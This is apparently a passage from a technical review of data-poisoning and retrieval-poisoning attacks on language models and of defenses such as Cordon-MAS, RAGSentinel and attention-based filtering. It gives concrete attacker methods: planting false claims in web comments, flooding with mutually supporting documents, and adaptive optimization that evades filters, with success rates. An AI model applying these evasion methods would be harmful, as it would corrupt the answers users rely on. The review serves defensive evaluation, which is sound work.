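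The delay has one advantage for the attacker, who can check whether the training attack worked by asking a new model about the claim without search, and can publish the search pages afterwards. The attacker therefore doesn't need to coordinate the training and search attacks precisely, or even intend to combine them. A campaign that publishes the same stories for years, such as the Pravda network, supplies material for both.

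Filters reduce the amount of planted text but don't check whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss this kind of poison because it is ordinary English. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents made no difference, probably because each planted comment was part of a different page. They also had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do to improve their data. Rewriting removed poison such as gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

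The required volume is a more serious obstacle for comments. Suppose implanting a belief takes 1 million tokens, the low end of Slocum and colleagues' range, and each comment contains about 50. The attacker would need 20,000 comments in the final dataset. With a 4% survival rate, that means posting about half a million, which would be conspicuous. This estimate is rough because it applies a fine-tuning result to pretraining, which could require many more tokens or, for an obscure subject, fewer. An attacker with many websites could publish whole articles instead.

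True text is the strongest protection on subjects that many people write about. Tian and Rizoiu found that the false answers persisted after further training without the false statements, and became more common in one test. Training on the corresponding true statements restored the direct answers, and models preferred the correct capital in at least 96% of comparisons.

The repair was sometimes incomplete. In one set of runs, models trained first on only the false capitals and then on the true ones scored 10.8% in the guessing game, which is about chance. Clean models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. When the original data had included the true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%. The severe damage may therefore be limited to cases where false text replaces true text, which is unlikely for a famous fact but realistic in a data void.

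### Checking against an older model

A defender could consult a model whose training ended before the campaign began. Its weights don't change, so nothing published later can affect its closed-book answers. If the older model still has a 2% chance of making the same error, using it instead of the newer model lowers the joint failure rate in the example from 15% back to 0.6%.

This check works only for facts that were already settled when the older model was trained. The older model has no useful answers about newer facts, private records, or most obscure subjects. The check therefore mainly protects questions that are already difficult to poison because there is so much true text about them.

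Disagreement between the two models is also a poor sign of an attack. Suppose they disagree on 10% of questions because facts have changed or the newer model is more accurate, and on another 0.1% because of poisoning. Then only about one in a hundred disagreements involves poisoning. Agreement is more informative because it means the shared answer predates the campaign, though it could still be an old misconception.

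The defender also has to know when the campaign started, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. The Pravda network has been publishing since 2022, and models from before then are far weaker than current ones, so using a model old enough to predate the campaign would mean accepting many more ordinary errors.

A current model from another company is easier to ask but less independent. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open collections, so text planted there could affect several companies' models at once. Agreement between those models could then come from a single attacker, as it can between retrieved pages.

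Besides comparing models, developers can compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as higher risk, as Graf and colleagues suggest. The researchers also suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. A campaign that runs its own websites could avoid these measures because they address comments added to existing pages.

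Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their training data and check which ones remain in the finished model. For testing memory-based defenses, harmless false facts about invented subjects would be more informative than backdoors. A developer could plant a different number of documents about each subject and measure how many it takes to change the model's closed-book answer.

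## Tests of defenses that rely on evidence other than agreement or memory

An attacker who can influence both the retrieved passages and the model's training data can make the two agree, so comparing them gives limited protection. Some defenses use other evidence by checking who published a passage, keeping its wording away from the model that writes the answer, or measuring how it affects a model's internal state. The attacker writes the passage, so this evidence is useful only if the attacker can't easily change it by rewording the passage.

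### Limits on who can supply passages

An allow-list restricts the search to publishers that the operator has approved. It would have kept Germain's hot-dog article out of the chatbots' answers, because the article was on a personal website. But it would exclude small and new publishers, which may be the only ones covering an obscure subject. It also doesn't stop an attacker who can post on an approved site, such as a wiki that anyone can edit.

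A limit on passages per source is less restrictive. Suppose two honest websites answer a question correctly, and an attacker's website has five pages with the same false answer. If the system allows one passage per website, the correct answer wins by two votes to one, but the attacker can win by three votes to two by spreading the pages over three websites. The limit therefore works only if the operator can tell which websites have the same owner. The Pravda network, for example, has about 150 websites.

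*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defenses, lists choosing sources with poisoning in mind and decentralized validation among the ways to reduce exposure. The experiments below don't test allow-lists or per-source limits, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. The closest test is Liang and colleagues' GraphRAG experiment, where correct trust scores roughly halved attack success. TriShieldRAG also used source labels, but its tests gave the planted documents an unfavorable label in advance.

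### Why copies of one source count as one piece of evidence

Even different owners may all repeat the same original report. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports already received:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the true answer, R is the set of existing reports and Z is the new one. The expression measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. If ten different-looking websites reword the same press release and add nothing, the last nine are epistemic Sybils.

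Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, both give the answer yes. If the reports are independent, the probability of yes is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If one copied the other, the probability is still 70%. If the reports look the same in both cases, a rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both, and it will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

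Having several readers read the same source can still help if they make different mistakes. In Bara's model, m reports whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent reports.

Bara tested this with a small language model that read invented memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Each memo implied a revenue somewhat different from the true one, an error that rereading couldn't remove. For each of 300 companies, Bara combined up to 32 estimates from one memo into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the calculation treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate and 26% with 32. When the calculation accounted for the shared memo, that rate stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, the rate was 93% for both calculations.

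The model also tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. A calculation that allowed for this gave a range that was accurate 94% to 95% of the time. With Bara's estimates in the formula above, ρ is about 0.81, and 32 readings of one memo provide only as much information as about 1.2 independent reports.

Another test checked whether a program could tell from the text which explanations came from the same memo. Changing the wording changed the number of groups it found by 1.43 on average, while raising the number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.04. This suggests that rewording could also mislead similarity filters such as CoordGuard, but the test was unusually hard because Bara had replaced the explanations with stock text that contained no details from the memos. The reworded passages in Lee and Kim's benchmark kept their shared false claim, and an embedding filter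 grouped most of them correctly.

These results come from one model and one kind of numerical question, with no attacker. Bara also gave the calculation the true origin of every estimate. On the web, publishers would have to declare their sources, and an attacker would want to hide a shared one. Suppose two honest articles credit the same news agency and three planted pages credit nobody. The honest answer gets two votes against three if the system counts passages, but only one against three if it counts declared origins, which makes the attack easier. A system could treat all pages without a documented origin as a single source. That would produce a tie here, but it would also take votes from honest publishers that don't document their sources.

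### Cordon-MAS and the model that never reads the passages

In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues withhold the retrieved passages from the model that writes the answer. They argue that a model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. In their tests, telling a model to look for contradictions reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%.

Cordon-MAS divides the work among four components:

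1. The extractor reads the retrieved passages and reduces them to short claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source.
2. The auditor compares the claims without seeing the passages. It calculates risk = influence × (1 − support) and rejects claims that score above 0.65. Influence is how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of claims on the same subject from other documents that agree with it.
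3. The gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer using only those claims.

The extractor removes persuasive wording, appeals to authority and instructions hidden in a passage, but it can pass on the false claim itself. The defense depends mainly on the auditor to stop that claim, and the auditor relies on agreement. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support has a risk of 0.9, so the auditor rejects it. If half of the related claims agree with it, the risk falls to 0.45 and the auditor approves it.

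The main test used 50 questions from each of five collections. The planted texts came from Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write passages that survive reranking and paraphrasing. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| System | Attack success, average of five collections | Attack success on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 27.5% | 62.0% |
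| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 60.0% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 44.0% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Cordon-MAS had the lowest rate on every collection, but the exact rate is uncertain. On SciFact, Yu and colleagues report rates from 2.0% to 26.5% across two samples of questions. The poison fraction is also unclear, because they describe planting one document per question but report counts that average about three retrieved planted documents per question. The extractor produced claims from only 28% of these documents, and they acknowledge that a better extractor might let more attacks through.

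Cordon-MAS answered 60% of questions when there was no attack, ranging from 79% on MS-MARCO to 40% on HotpotQA, where many questions require combining documents. Its answers were more accurate than those of the undefended system, but this didn't always make up for the refusals. On Natural Questions, it answered half of the questions and got 78% of those right, or 39% of all questions, while the undefended system got 66% of all questions right. On SciFact, Cordon-MAS got 64% of all questions right and the undefended system got 46%.

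Tests that removed one component at a time suggest that isolation gives little protection unless something else checks the claims. Attack success averaged 6% for the full system, 29% without the gate and 41% without the auditor. In the last case, the synthesizer still never read a raw passage, yet the rate was higher than the 27.5% for the undefended system in the main test. The two sets of runs may not be fully comparable.

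An attacker can therefore return to flooding. In tests by Yu and colleagues, planted documents that supported one another bypassed the auditor 70.3% of the time. They give final attack success rates of 8% and 10%, but calculated these by scaling the bypass rates, not by counting endorsed answers. Elsewhere they report a rate of 46.9% on SciFact, which fell to 26.5% when the auditor also judged whether claims were plausible.

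That plausibility check uses the model's prior knowledge. Yu and colleagues tested the check against five planted documents per question, written in the style of CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as outdated. The attack succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact, compared with 62% without a defense, and never succeeded on Natural Questions, where the model probably knew more of the answers. Cordon-MAS therefore depends on both agreement and memory when an attacker coordinates several documents. Yu and colleagues conclude that it would need outside evidence, such as records of a document's origin or a verified knowledge base.

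### RAGSentinel and shifts in a separate model

Quan and colleagues designed RAGSentinel to detect planted passages from their effect on a separate encoder:

1. The encoder processes the question alone, then the question with each passage. The change in its internal state is the passage's shift.
2. RAGSentinel keeps the dimensions that respond most and scales down unusually large shifts. It then subtracts the average shift, which removes most of what the passages share because they concern the same question.
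3. It finds the geometric median of the adjusted shifts, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It scores each passage by how far its direction differs from the median and from its nearest neighbors.
4. It removes passages with high scores and gives the reader at most half of the retrieved set, starting with the lowest scores.

This defense is still a majority test, but it compares internal states instead of answers or wording. With one planted passage in ten, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32–61% to 3–11% across three benchmarks and three small reader models. Clean accuracy stayed the same in one of the nine benchmark and reader combinations and fell by 2 to 15 points in the others. With four planted passages in ten, which is still a minority, attack success averaged 36%.

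RAGSentinel's certificate guarantees that no planted passage will reach the reader if planted passages make up less than half of the retrieved set, honest passages have similar shifts, and every planted shift points well away from every honest one. The last condition is the main weakness, because an attacker could try to write a passage that violates it. Quan and colleagues state that not every false document will meet this condition.

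The numerical conditions are also strict. With one planted passage in ten, the average honest shift must be more than 1.25 times as long as the largest distance between honest shifts. Subtracting the average in step 2 makes the ten shifts add up to zero, so the planted shift is nine times as long as the average honest shift and points the opposite way. The planted shift must therefore be more than 11 times as long as the largest distance between honest shifts, which is unlikely unless the honest passages are nearly identical.

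One of Quan and colleagues' own examples doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The question is at what age people can withdraw money from an IRA, a US retirement account, and two planted passages give 45 instead of 59½. The theorem applies only if every planted passage scores higher than every honest one, but one planted passage scored 1.84 while two honest pages scored 1.92 and 1.95. RAGSentinel still removed both planted passages because its cutoff was 1.11, so, like PRA-RAG, it worked in a case that its proof doesn't cover.

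In the adaptive tests, the attacker generated 50 candidate passages per question, ran them through a copy of RAGSentinel's procedure and planted the one most likely to evade a particular step. One version of the attack imitated the direction of honest shifts, another kept the shift just small enough to avoid scaling, and the third avoided the dimensions that RAGSentinel examines. These attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time across the three benchmarks, compared with 4% to 9% for the ordinary attack with the same reader.

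The attacker knew the algorithm but was not told which encoder the defender used, and could not query that encoder, see the shifts it produced or learn which passages the filter removed. The attacker used the encoder BGE-M3 as a stand-in, and the defender may have used the same one, since it is RAGSentinel's default. A defender who picks a popular public encoder has a fairly short list to choose from, so the choice is a weak secret by the standard of Kerckhoffs' principle. The more important limitation is that the attacker only selected from existing candidates and targeted one step at a time. Quan and colleagues leave tests of attackers with direct access to the encoder to future work.

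### Filtering by attention

A language model assigns attention weights to the earlier words in its input as it generates each new word. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) use these weights to estimate how much each passage influenced the answer. They reason that if one planted passage overrides nine benign ones, it should receive an unusually large share of attention.

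The filter adds up the attention each passage receives and converts it to a percentage of the total. If the variance of these percentages is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the operator expects an attacker to plant. At the default threshold of 26.2, if nine of ten passages receive equal attention, the tenth triggers the filter when it receives more than about a quarter of the total.

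With GPT-4o as the reader and one planted passage in ten, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on RealtimeQA from 26.6% to 9.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 55.6% to 61.4%. It lowered accuracy without an attack from 69.8% to 63.0%. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues used a Mistral model's weights instead. An operator can use this defense with a closed commercial model in the same way, but the weights then come from a different model than the one that answers.

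Combining the filter with RobustRAG's keyword method gave higher accuracy under attack and lower attack success than the keyword method alone in all 18 settings tested.

Choudhary and colleagues assume that planted passages are a minority and that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. If only one does, the filter may remove it because it attracts the most attention. If several planted passages share the influence, it may be that none stands out. This may partly explain why most InceptionRAG attacks, which use two passages, still succeeded against the filter. As Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, attention is also only a rough measure of influence, because a high weight doesn't prove that a word caused the answer.

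Their adaptive attack is the most direct in this group. With full access to the model, the question and the other retrieved passages, they repeatedly changed the text of a planted passage to make the false answer more likely and spread attention more evenly. Across twelve combinations of model, benchmark and optimization method, attack success ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22%.

They tested only 20 questions per benchmark, so the 35% figure represents seven successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. They also favored questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded, so the rates are hard to compare with their main results.

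The optimization took 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical at scale, and few attackers know exactly which passages a search will return. But a few hours of computing could be worthwhile for an attacker with one valuable target, such as a question about a company's finances. The researchers also stopped each attack after at most 100 steps, so a longer run might succeed more often.

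### How strong the adaptive attackers were

The adaptive tests of these defenses used attackers with very different access. The table includes two defenses from earlier sections, RAGuard and TriShieldRAG.

| Defense | What the attacker did | What the attacker knew or could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Had GPT-4 or people rewrite the planted texts | How the filter works, but no feedback from it | The filter still caught at least 92% of planted texts |
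| TriShieldRAG | Changed the formatting of planted documents | The defense's specification | Attack success on Natural Questions rose from 1% to 62% |
| Cordon-MAS | Planted documents that support one another | How the auditor works | The attack bypassed the auditor 70.3% of the time |
| RAGSentinel | Chose the best of 50 passages | The full algorithm, but not the defender's encoder or its decisions | Attack success of up to 11% |
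| Attention filter | Optimized the text against the whole system | The model, the question, the other passages and the filter | Attack success of up to 35% |

The defenses can't be ranked by the last column because the tests used attackers of different strength. RAGSentinel's 11% looks better than the attention filter's 35%, but the attacker in the RAGSentinel test had less information and did much less optimization. If that attacker had been able to optimize text against RAGSentinel's encoder, the rate might have stayed at 11% or risen well above 35%. The attackers in the CoordGuard tests, who selected passages using the detector's score, fall between these two attackers in strength.

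A person who rewrites passages and can see which ones get through a filter may quickly learn to evade it. The writers in the tests by Cheng and colleagues had no such feedback, so RAGuard's results provide little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who can test passages on a copy of the filter.

A successful weak attack is more informative than a failed one. Any stronger attacker could also use the formatting change that Mohanty and colleagues used against TriShieldRAG, whereas a stronger attack may succeed where a weak one failed. Each measured success rate is therefore roughly a minimum for attackers with at least the same access, apart from sampling error. Only a proof can set a maximum, and RAGSentinel's proof applies only when planted passages are already easy to separate from honest ones.

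Passing a test against a weak attacker can be enough for some uses. If a company's employees can add files to a shared folder but can't see the retrieval system's settings, an attacker who knows only the published algorithm is a reasonable model of the threat. A public chatbot that uses an open-weight model and a published defense faces attackers who can run copies of both and test passages privately. For that chatbot, the attention filter's test is the most relevant of the five, even though the filter's results look worse than RAGSentinel's.
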